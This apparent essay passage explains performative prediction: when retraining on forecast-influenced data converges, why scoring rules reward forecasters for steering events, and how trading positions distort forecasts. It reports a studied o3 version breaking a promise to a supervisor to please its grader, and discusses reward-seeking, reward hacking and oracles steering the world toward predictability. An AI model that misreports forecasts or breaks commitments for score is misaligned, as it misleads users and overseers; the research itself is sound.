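If the first published forecast in the running example is 0.6, the next ones are 0.42, 0.384 and 0.3768. Their distances from 0.375 are 0.225, 0.045, 0.009 and 0.0018. The distance shrinks by a factor of five each time because the feedback strength is one fifth.

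### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which this happens for models with many parameters. It uses three quantities.

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Movement of the data means the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if work is the amount of probability moved times the distance.
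- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the data or the parameters move by one unit, the slope changes by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum amount of curvature. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl that is nowhere flat.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial distance. For the Brier score on a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the feedback strength ε is below one.

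The proof takes two models a distance d apart and bounds the distance between their retrained successors. The two models produce data that differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, repeated retraining converges on the same model from any starting point.

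When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a self-defeating forecast might have q(p) = 1 − p, so that each extra point in the forecast lowers the real probability by a point. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but a developer who starts at 0.3 will publish 0.7 next, then 0.3 again, and keep alternating between the two.

The curvature of the loss matters just as much as weak feedback. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the loss is βyθ, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The stable model is θ = 0. The loss is a straight line in θ, with no curvature, so the best fit is at one end of the range unless y is zero. From any start other than zero, retraining alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is.

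Even below the threshold, the theorem makes the idealized assumption that the developer has enough data in each round to know D(θ) exactly. With limited data, the original guarantee requires feedback no stronger than half the threshold and a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of variables describing each case. Guarantees from later research require far less data.

### Beyond the threshold

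When retraining fails to converge, a better algorithm is unlikely to solve the general problem efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, just above the threshold, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient method. This result applies to the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier.

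*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that retraining can converge despite strong feedback if part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, and if the developer adds a penalty for large parameters (regularisation).

The penalty can make forecasts settle on a wrong value. Suppose that publishing a forecast θ of a price change makes the real change 1 + 2θ. A developer who starts at 0 and retrains on each observed change will publish 1, 3, 7 and 15, and the forecasts will keep growing without limit. If the developer adds a penalty of 2θ² to the squared error and minimises the sum, each new forecast is a third of the last observed change. The forecasts become 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 and approach 1. But when the forecast is 1, the real change is 3. The only correct forecast is −1, and penalised retraining moves away from it.

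Oesterheld and colleagues object to penalties of this kind for probability forecasts, because a penalised scoring rule no longer rewards honesty, even for events that the forecast cannot influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* offers a partial remedy. When the response is linear, the developer can calculate the feedback strength from two consecutive updates and use it to find the correct forecast. In the bank-run example, the forecast fell by 0.18 and then by 0.036, so the feedback strength is 0.036 / 0.18 = 0.2. The calculation goes wrong if something else, such as a recession, changed the number of runs between the two rounds.

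### Why a stable forecast can be the worst one

Suppose depositors follow the forecast much more closely than in the running example, so that q(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p. The feedback strength is below one, so retraining converges. Starting from 0.90, it produces the following sequence.

| Published forecast | Real probability | Forecast minus reality | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
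| 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| 0.725 | 0.669 | 0.056 | 0.225 |
| Eventually 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |

With each round of retraining, the forecasts match reality more closely but score worse, because retraining also moves the probability of a run towards 50%, where runs are hardest to predict. Of all the forecasts that the developer could publish every time, 0.50 has the worst expected score, and 0 and 1 have the best, at 0.125 each. Runs occur at 12.5% of banks when the forecast is 0 and at 87.5% when it is 1, so even a performatively optimal forecast can be very bad for depositors.

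Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen with other losses and to any degree. In their example the outcome is εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, where z is the outcome. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

The only stable model is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and θ = 0 has the highest risk. Retraining still converges as long as ε is below γ/β, so between these two values it leads to the worst model. Its loss can exceed the optimum by any amount if the range of possible parameters is wide enough.

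This is consistent with an earlier result from Perdomo and colleagues, that stable and optimal models are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. In the original bank-run example this limit is 0.2, and the two forecasts, 0.375 and 0.333, are only 0.042 apart. With a feedback strength of 0.75, the limit rises to 0.75. The stable forecast is then 0.50, and no probability is more than 0.5 away from it, so the bound still holds but excludes nothing. Stability is a reasonable substitute for optimality when feedback is weak, but a developer who has not measured the feedback cannot assume that it is weak.

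### How a developer could find the optimum

Miller and colleagues also show when a developer can find the performatively optimal model. This can be hard because the performative risk may not be convex, or bowl-shaped, even if the loss is. If it is convex, it has no separate valleys, so standard search methods will find the lowest point.

They prove that the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and mixture dominance holds. This condition concerns a model whose parameters are a weighted average of two other models' parameters. Any fixed model's loss on the averaged model's data must be no higher than its loss on a mixture of the other two models' data in the same proportions. Straight-line response functions for yes-or-no events always meet this condition, and with the Brier score their risk is convex up to a feedback strength of 0.5. The original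 bank-run example has a feedback strength of 0.2, well inside this limit.

For some kinds of response to a forecast, the performative risk can be convex however strong the response is. Miller and colleagues describe an election in which a forecast of a large winning margin keeps some people from voting. The forecast shifts the expected margin by an amount proportional to the model's parameters and leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged.

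One proposed method for responses of this type has two stages. The developer first deploys various models to estimate how people react, then uses that estimate to calculate the best model. In the bank-run example, two forecasts would be enough. If the system publishes 0.30 for half of a large group of similar banks and 0.60 for the rest, 36% of the first half and 42% of the second will suffer runs. The run rate rises by 6 points when the forecast rises by 30, which is a slope of 0.2. The developer can then calculate the optimal forecast, 0.333.

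Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in experiments this approach needed far fewer rounds than gradual retraining, but that it depends on choosing the right type of response function. The system must also deliberately vary the forecasts it publishes. If it always publishes the same number for the same kind of bank, its developer cannot separate the effect of the forecast from the condition of the bank. In this case the variation does harm, since publishing 0.60 instead of 0.30 causes six extra runs for every hundred banks.

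### Accurate forecasts without continuity

The results so far assume that the response to a forecast has no jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that this assumption is unnecessary if the forecaster can randomise. With a practical amount of data and computing, such a forecaster can produce forecasts that are calibrated after people have reacted to them. It doesn't need to know the response function, which can have any shape.

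Calibrated forecasts match the frequency of events, so runs occur at 30% of the banks given a 30% chance of one. Perdomo's guarantee is stronger because it also covers a list of checks that the developer chooses in advance. For example, the developer can require the forecasts to match the frequency of runs among small banks, or among banks with many large depositors. The error on each check shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases.

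The method comes from research on forecasting against an opponent. Some algorithms keep their forecasts calibrated even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and depositors can't undermine a forecast more than such an adversary could. One of these algorithms, K29, adds up its earlier errors for each candidate forecast, giving more weight to errors from cases that resemble the present one and from forecasts close to the candidate. It publishes a candidate for which the weighted errors cancel out, or 0 or 1 if there is none. The developer keeps the forecasting rule from every round and later picks one at random for each new case.

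Perdomo also shows that such calibration guarantees little. Suppose the real probability is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster that tosses a coin between 50% and a number very slightly above it is right on average, and it can pass every check that does not itself depend on a sudden jump. Its Brier score is about 0.25. If it always published 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the score would be 0.01. Always publishing 100% would give the same score. The calibrated forecaster has almost the worst score possible in this setting, and its forecasts don't help predict which events will happen.

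Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events as well as predict them. Oesterheld and colleagues, who are concerned with the safety of very capable systems, treat any incentive other than honest prediction as a problem. They agree with Perdomo on the mathematics but disagree about whether the optimum is desirable.

Farina and Perdomo extend the approach from calibration to stability in general. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer uses one, a random choice among all the models the algorithm has produced is approximately stable. This holds for any response, including one that changes the model's inputs as well as the outcomes. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues doesn't apply here because it concerns a single stable model.

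Retraining on all past data can keep forecasts right on average, while retraining only on the latest round may not. Suppose a central bank rescues any bank whose forecast chance of a run is above 50%, and every other bank suffers a run. If the developer starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains only on the latest round, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 and are always completely wrong. If the developer retrains on the whole record, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.57, and then settle around 50%. About half of the banks suffer runs, so these forecasts are right on average. A system that always published 51% would prevent every run by triggering a rescue each time, but it would be wrong about every bank.

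### Neural networks and real markets

The theory's assumptions fit large neural networks badly, because a network's loss is not convex in its parameters, let alone strongly convex. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that for non-convex losses, known methods only reach models at which the loss is approximately flat, given the data the model produces. Small adjustments to such a model would bring little improvement, but a very different model might fit the same data much better.

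Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how people will react, because two networks with very different parameters can publish identical forecasts, and depositors see only the forecasts. Newer research therefore measures how far the outputs differ. This approach requires the loss to be strongly convex in the outputs but not in the parameters, a condition the Brier score meets. These assumptions are more realistic for neural networks, although people's response must still be weak and free of jumps, and each full retraining must still find the best fit. Perdomo's calibration method also avoids the problem, because it could in principle adjust a network's published numbers without changing the network.

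Markets and bank runs break other assumptions, including the assumption that the same forecast always draws the same response. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of the theory in which the response also depends on the previous state of the world. In these versions, retraining can still converge if the data respond weakly enough to both the model and their own past.

Perdomo's 2025 result assumes that a forecast changes outcomes but not the information behind later forecasts. A forecaster that reads market prices violates this assumption if its forecasts move those prices. The result also assumes that the forecast for one case affects only that case, but a run on one bank can frighten another bank's customers. Farina and Perdomo need neither assumption, but their guarantee is for an average over many rounds. That is little help to someone deciding whether to believe a forecast about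 a 65% fall in the Nasdaq before the end of 2030, because that event will happen once or not at all.

No part of this theory has been fully tested outside simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded how real data change across a range of deployed models. Most experiments take a fixed dataset, such as a file of loan applicants, and add an invented rule for how people respond.

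Markets also contain many forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues find that in a model of a prediction market, prices settle close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. This result does not cover a trader large enough to move the price alone. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study multiple systems that retrain on data they all influence, such as trading algorithms. Their matrix records how strongly each system's model can shift every system's next model, including its own. Retraining is guaranteed to converge if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which repeated feedback eventually multiplies a disturbance, is below one.

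Two systems that would each converge alone may fail to converge together. Suppose that a one-unit change in either system's model shifts its own next model by 0.5 and the other's by 0.6. Each would converge alone, with a feedback strength of 0.5, but together they have a spectral radius of 1.1, so a small shared error can grow by 10% each round. If only the first system influenced the second, the radius would be 0.5 and both would converge, because the first system's errors would not return to it through the second. A developer who tests a forecasting system alone would miss its effect on the other system.

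## Does rewarding accuracy teach a forecaster to steer events?

A forecaster that can influence an event can improve its score by matching the real probability more closely or by making the event easier to predict. In the running example, where q(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is 37.5%, but a forecast of 33.3% scores best. After that forecast is published, 36.7% of the banks suffer runs, so it understates the risk by 3.3 percentage points. It scores better than the honest forecast because the understatement keeps some depositors calm.

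### Why predictable events score better

An honest forecaster's expected Brier score for an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster that can influence the event can improve its expected score by moving the probability closer to 0 or 1.

Suppose the system lowers its forecast from 37.5% to 36.5%. The real probability falls to 37.3%, which makes a run slightly easier to predict and improves the expected score by 0.0005. The forecast is also now 0.8 points too low, which worsens the score by 0.00006. Lowering the forecast by each further point brings nearly the same gain, but the penalty grows with the square of the gap. At 33.3%, the added penalty from another small step would cancel the gain.

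Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues start from a known result about strictly proper rules, under which only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score when forecasts don't affect the event. Each such rule corresponds to a bowl-shaped curve G(p), the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p, where higher is better. For the Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p), which is lowest at 50% and highest at 0 and 1. If the curve were a straight line, every forecast would earn the same expected score and honesty would have no advantage. The bowl shape needed to reward honesty therefore also gives forecasters higher expected scores on predictable events.

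A forecaster who publishes p when the real probability is q has an expected score of G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), where G′ is the slope of the curve. If a is the feedback strength, raising the forecast slightly changes the expected score at the rate

G″(p)(q − p) + a G′(p)

where G″ is the curvature. The part with q − p pulls the forecast towards the real probability. The part with a pulls it up the side of the bowl, and disappears when the forecast has no influence. At the best forecast between 0 and 1 the two cancel, so

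p − q = a × G′(p) / G″(p)

For the Brier score, this simplifies to p − q = a(p − 0.5). In the running example, 0.2 × (0.333 − 0.5) gives the error of −0.033. With the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the best forecast is 33.7%, so the choice of rule makes little difference here.

The table applies the Brier score to four kinds of bank. The last is the bank with three correct forecasts.

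| Real probability after forecast p | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Real probability then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.2p | 37.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| 0.1 + 0.2p | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.6 − 0.5p | 40% | 42.5% | 38.75% |
| p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% | 94.6% |

In the second row, the system scores best when it gives depositors a forecast of zero risk, even though one bank in ten will suffer a run. The forecast in the third row is self-defeating, meaning that a higher forecast makes a run less likely. The system therefore exaggerates the risk, and fewer banks suffer runs than if its forecast had been honest. Steering events to improve a score can do good in this way, but the good is coincidental because the score doesn't reward it.

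The last row is the most worrying. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, but a forecast of 100% scores 0.054, and lower is better. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, which leads to runs at 8% of the banks and scores 0.078. A system that optimised its Brier score would therefore publish 100% and cause runs at almost every bank.

### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

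Oesterheld and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are almost never the best-scoring ones. At a fixed point, p equals q, so the equation above holds only if a × G′(p) is zero. This means that either the forecast has no influence at that point, or it is exactly at the minimum of G, which is 50% for the Brier score. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad class, the chance that either condition holds is zero. The theorem covers forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 and events with any number of outcomes.

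Weak influence does not remove the problem either. They show that, for any strictly proper rule and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a response function with a feedback strength below one for which that probability is the only correct forecast, but another forecast gets a better score.

They also limit how large the error can be. The error is at most the feedback strength times the ratio of slope to curvature. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no event, this limit is never more than half the feedback strength. With a feedback strength of 0.2, the best-scoring forecast can therefore be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, and in the second row of the table it is wrong by that much. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the fixed point is at most the limit on the error divided by 1 − a. In the running example this gives 0.033 / 0.8 = 0.042, which equals the gap between 37.5%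 and 33.3%.

To measure errors in less tidy cases, the researchers generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them. The median error, measured as the straight-line distance between the published and real probabilities, was 0.076, and the average was 0.100. An error of 0.1 could mean that one outcome's probability is 7 percentage points too high and another's is 7 points too low. The researchers conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in this setting. These figures depend on the choice of random functions, most of which give the forecast far more influence than it has in the running example, and nobody knows whether real responses look like this.

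### A scoring rule that almost works

The error is a × G′/G″, so for yes-or-no events a designer can reduce it by making the slope small relative to the curvature at every probability. If the slope is exponential, G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. Keeping the error to one point when the feedback strength is 0.2 requires a K of 20. In the running example, the best forecast is then 38.75% and the real probability is 37.75%.

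The drawback is that errors matter far more at high probabilities than at low ones. The penalty for a small misstatement is proportional to the curvature, so with K = 20 it is 28 times as large at 67% as at 50%, and about nine million times as large at 90% as at 10%. A model trained on such a score could learn to be accurate only at the highest probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a human expert would have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. They prove that every rule with equally good guarantees has this defect, and that it worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

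The exponential rule also introduces a preference for the highest forecast when a bank has several correct ones, because its G(p) rises across the whole range from 0 to 1. For the bank in the last row of the table, the rule most rewards a run forecast close to 90%. If the developer asked for the probability that the bank *survives* the month, the same rule would favor a run probability close to 10%. A developer who knows which outcome is better can use this preference, but the wording of the question then determines which outcome the forecaster pushes toward.

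When a question has three or more possible outcomes, such as whether a bank suffers a run, needs a rescue or gets through the month without trouble, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When feedback is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee is still roughly proportional to the feedback strength. Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions and adding up the scores doesn't help if the probabilities must total 100%, because the sum is itself a scoring rule for three outcomes.

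Under ordinary proper scoring, the only way to fully remove a forecaster's incentive to steer events is to reduce the forecast's influence on them. A different way of grading forecasts, or of choosing which outcomes to train on, may also remove it.

### Would a trained model do this?

The theorems describe which forecast scores best. A trained model might never find that forecast, or might have learned to do something other than maximise its score. Whether rewarding accuracy teaches a system to steer events was already an issue in the debate over oracle AI, a proposed kind of AI that only answers questions or makes predictions. Supporters hope that a system without goals or actions of its own might be safe even if it were far more capable than people. Critics object that an answer is also an action if people respond to it.

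In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, call an oracle consequence-aware if it considers the effect of its forecast when choosing what to publish, and consequence-blind if it does not. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the oracle published 80%, and a 30% chance if it published 30%. A consequence-aware oracle that aims for the best expected score will publish 80%, because its expected Brier score would be 0.16 rather than 0.21, and lower is better. An oracle that only reports its honest estimate has no reason to prefer either forecast.

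They fear that a very capable oracle would steer the world towards predictability on a large scale, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of an AI. That would require much more influence than an oracle gets from publishing a single number about a bank. They also describe a partial safeguard. People usually change their plans when they read a forecast that those plans will end badly, so a self-fulfilling forecast tends to describe something its readers find acceptable. The safeguard fails when each person gains by acting on bad news, as when investors sell before a predicted slump or depositors withdraw their money before a predicted bank run.

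### The case that ordinary training is safe

The best reason to doubt that rewarding accuracy teaches a forecaster to steer events is that developers usually train forecasters on events that are already over. The model receives information from 2024, forecasts an event from 2025, and gets a score. Its output can't change what happened in 2025, so a is zero in the formula for the change in expected score. Only the part that pulls the forecast towards the real probability remains, and a model that learned to move its forecasts away from that probability would lose points.

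This argument still holds for some kinds of retraining on the model's own results. If the developer collects the outcomes that followed the published forecasts and fits a new model to them as a fixed record, the record does not change while the new model learns. That is why retraining in the running example leads to the honest forecast of 37.5% rather than 33.3%.

Rubi and Johannes reply that past data don't determine the behaviour that matters. A model that reports honest estimates and one that maximises its expected score make the same forecasts as long as they have no influence on events, so training can't distinguish between them. Their forecasts differ only after deployment, when people start to read them.

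The same post contains a good argument that training is more likely to produce an honest forecaster. An honest forecaster and a score-maximiser both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also work out which number to publish, and this extra work brings no reward during training. Training may therefore favour simply reporting the estimate. This argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that has already learned to pursue scores on other tasks, because it does not have to learn to pursue them from forecasting.

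Some training uses events whose outcomes aren't yet known. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a developer applies this to live forecasts. The system publishes slightly different numbers for similar banks, and once it's clear which banks suffered runs, training shifts it towards the numbers that scored well. The scores now partly reflect each forecast's effect on its readers, so training pulls the forecasts towards 33.3%, even if the system has no information about depositors. If the developer applies reinforcement learning only to old questions, nobody reads the practice forecasts, so the sceptic's argument still holds.

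### Selection without intent

A developer can reward influence by accident by keeping the model with the best live record. Suppose two versions each cover their own large group of banks from the running example. The honest version always publishes 37.5%, and the dishonest version always publishes 33.3%. The dishonest version scores better by 0.001 on average, so a developer who compares their records will eventually keep it.

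If runs at different banks are independent, each version would need to make about 150,000 forecasts before the difference in their scores reached twice its standard error, so influence this weak would have almost no effect on which version is selected. If the response is instead 0.125 + 0.75p, an honest forecast of 50% has the worst possible score, and 28 forecasts from each version would be enough to favour one that always publishes 0. Accidental selection for steering is therefore a serious risk mainly where forecasts have strong effects or where a developer compares very large numbers of them.

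*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines the risk that a learning algorithm will improve its results by changing its own future data, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. This incentive is present from the start, but a learner trained only for immediate performance may not act on it. When the researchers added an outer layer of training that adjusted the learners according to their performance over time, the learners sometimes began to do so. In a simulated recommendation service, strong versions of this outer training improved performance partly by changing the users.

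A small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread when nobody rewards it. The reward depends only on the quality of an action, but some actions also have an unrelated trait. Reinforcement learning made the trait more common overall when it was more common among good actions, and less common when it was more common among bad ones. The trait could not spread if no available action had it.

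For forecasting, this suggests that developers should worry about any habit that correlates with good live scores, such as publishing more extreme numbers. But selection can't favour steering among forecasts that nobody reads, or among versions of a forecaster that all publish the same number.

### Searching for a better-scoring forecast

A capable forecaster might also work out by reasoning that it can steer events. Before publishing, it could consider several numbers, estimate how depositors would react to each, and choose the one with the best expected score. It would need to know that people will read the forecast, predict their response, and aim for a good score instead of an honest answer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, which suggests that predicting the response was still a weakness in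 2025, though it is unlikely to remain one for long.

Such a forecaster might try to improve its results on more than the current question. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a myopic oracle, which tries to do well on each question separately, from one that tries to do well across its whole record. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy would benefit from forecasts that led people to ask it many easy questions. One that minimised its total error would benefit if people asked it fewer questions, or none. A forecaster that can act after it publishes can also help its earlier forecast come true.

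Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which helps to separate this route from accidental selection. Reward-hacking means getting a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A model that publishes 33.3% because an earlier developer kept the best-scoring version is reward-hacking without reward-seeking. A model that works out the effect of 33.3% and publishes it for the score is doing both. A model that considers 33.3% but publishes 37.5% because it expects the developer to check is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and its forecasts would look honest for as long as it expected the check.

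### Do current models pursue their score?

The best evidence on reward-seeking comes from coding. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, did the study with OpenAI.

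A model that serves its users and a model that pleases its grader behave alike when the grader rewards good service. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users sometimes still leaned towards the grader.

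Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another experiment, the honesty of a late version of the model depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. After reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke the promise 87% of the time, about as often as before it read any documents. When the preferences in the documents were swapped, the rate fell to 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

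These results may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the findings on o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also found large differences between models. Training an open model from OpenAI to cheat on coding tasks raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, while similar training raised the shift in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, from 2 to 15.

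The variety of training may explain some of the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that pursuing reward has an advantage when training covers many different tasks, because the same reasoning works on all of them, unlike task-specific habits. The general-purpose models that firms now use for forecasting were trained on very varied tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training.

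The work of Højmark and colleagues and of van der Weij and colleagues makes it more plausible that a forecaster built on a general-purpose model would pursue its score. But neither group tested forecasters, and none of these experiments gave a model the chance to improve a forecast's score by changing the event.

Findings about coding models may or may not apply to forecasters. A coding model can often raise its score with little effort by matching a style or tampering with a test. A forecaster's score depends on what happens, so a model seeking a high score mostly has to forecast well, exploit loose wording in the question, or change the event. When its forecasts have little influence, reward-seeking and honest forecasting will look almost the same. Developers would then have years of good results from a system whose behaviour might change once enough people began to follow its forecasts.

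## What changes when the forecaster also trades?

A forecaster with a position can profit from a forecast that lowers its accuracy score. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse steering that comes from the score alone. In the running example, that steering only moves the forecast from 37.5% to 33.3%. A position adds an incentive that can be much stronger and can push the forecast in either direction.

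### A position in the running example

Suppose the system that forecasts bank runs also holds contracts that each pay one dollar if the bank suffers a run. Its developer trains it to minimise its expected Brier score minus k times the value of a contract. Here k is the number of contracts held multiplied by the weight the developer gives a dollar relative to a Brier point. If the system holds 1,000 contracts and the developer treats a full Brier point as worth $1,000, k is 1. A negative k means the system gains if there is no run.

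If the system keeps the contracts until they settle, each is worth q(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p on average. The system therefore minimises

0.6p² − 0.4p + 0.3 − k(0.3 + 0.2p)

where the first three terms are the expected Brier score. Raising p slightly changes the total at the rate 1.2p − 0.4 − 0.2k. At the best forecast this rate is zero, so

p = 1/3 + k/6

With k = 1, the system publishes 50%, but the real probability is 40%. About three more banks in every hundred suffer runs than if the system had no position.

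The system can also profit without waiting for the contracts to settle. Suppose the market price moves to whatever number the system publishes, and the system sells at once. Each contract is then worth p, so the system minimises

0.6p² − 0.4p + 0.3 − kp

The rate of change is now 1.2p − 0.4 − k, and the best forecast is

p = 1/3 + k/1.2

The same position now distorts the forecast five times as much. A one-point rise in the forecast raises the sale price by one cent, but it raises the average payout at settlement by only a fifth of a cent, because the feedback strength is 0.2.

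| k | Forecast if held to settlement | Real probability | Forecast if sold at once | Real probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 30% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 54.2% | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 38.3% | 75% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 100% | 50% |

In the first and last rows, the formula for an immediate sale gives numbers outside the range from 0 to 100%, so the system publishes the nearest possible forecast.

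With k = 0.25 and contracts held to settlement, the system publishes the honest forecast, because a small bet on a run exactly cancels its incentive to improve its score by reassuring depositors. To use this effect, a developer would have to know the feedback strength and prevent the system from trading any further.

For any straight-line response with a feedback strength a below one half, holding the contracts to settlement moves the forecast by

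ka / (2(1 − 2a))

If the system sells immediately after publishing, the a in the numerator is replaced by m, the fraction of the way that the market price moves towards the published forecast. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, so their a is zero, and a weather forecaster who holds contracts to settlement gains nothing by lying. But a weather forecaster who can sell immediately after publishing can gain by lying if the market follows the forecast. A forecaster can therefore have a reason to mislead people about an event it can't influence.

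When a forecast is self-defeating, a system that plans to sell its contracts at once profits from publishing a higher forecast than one that plans to hold them. For the bank that the central bank is more likely to rescue when the forecast is high, q(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. With k = 1, a system that plans to sell at once publishes 67.5%, while one that plans to hold publishes 30%. The real chance of a run is then 45%, so by understating the danger the second system makes a rescue less likely and its own contracts more valuable.

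The analysis so far takes the system's position as given, but a trading system chooses its own. Suppose contracts on a run in the original example cost 37.5 cents, the honest price. If the system buys one, it will publish 50%, and the contract will be worth 40 cents on average, a gain of 2.5 cents. If it bets against a run, it will publish 16.7%, runs will become less likely, and it will gain 4.2 cents on average. Both forecasts have the same expected Brier score, so the system does better overall by betting against a run. Depositors also benefit, but only because the reassuring forecast happens to be more profitable in this example.

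### When money at stake keeps a forecaster honest

Economists have traditionally expected money to improve forecasts, since traders who are wrong lose it. Scott Alexander argues similarly on Astral Codex Ten that if AI forecasters disagree, people should trust the one that wins money from the others in prediction markets. A trader who can't affect the event and holds every contract to settlement profits only by estimating probabilities better than the market. Such a trader has a good reason to research carefully and no financial reason to publish a false number.

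The formula shows when this argument works. If the system has little influence over the event, *a* is small, so a trader who holds to settlement gains little from a misleading forecast. Competing traders keep *m* small. If the system publishes 50% when the real probability is 40%, anyone who knows this can sell contracts at 50 cents and expect to gain ten cents on each. Their sales push the price back down before the system can sell much.

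Competition does less to protect depositors. Other traders can move the price to the real probability of 40%, but that probability already includes the runs the forecast has caused. The price is then accurate, and the system still profits on contracts it bought at 37.5 cents.

A reputation makes k small because it raises the value of accuracy compared with a trading profit, but only if customers can notice the distortion. If a system publishes a 50% chance of a run at each bank and runs occur at 40% of them, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 100 independent forecasts. Reputation offers much less protection for a single forecast about a rare event, such as a crash in the Nasdaq.

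Audits could help where a record of outcomes is too short. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a user who can audit an expert and penalize failure. Strictly proper scoring rules still don't deter manipulation in this model, but a simple class of other rules does.

Trading profits are therefore good evidence of skill only when the trader has little influence. In the running example, a system that buys at 37.5 cents and publishes 50% earns an average return of almost 7%, all of it from its own effect on depositors. Profits also don't show that a firm trades on the same number it publishes.

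### Are AI forecasters after the user's money?

In the same post, from July 2026, Alexander argues that AI forecasters are easier to deal with than prediction markets because they "aren't after your money". His main concern is the wording of questions. Traders look for gaps between a contract's rules and what most people think it means, and bet accordingly. Someone who asks an AI a loosely worded question can tell it to answer the question they meant.

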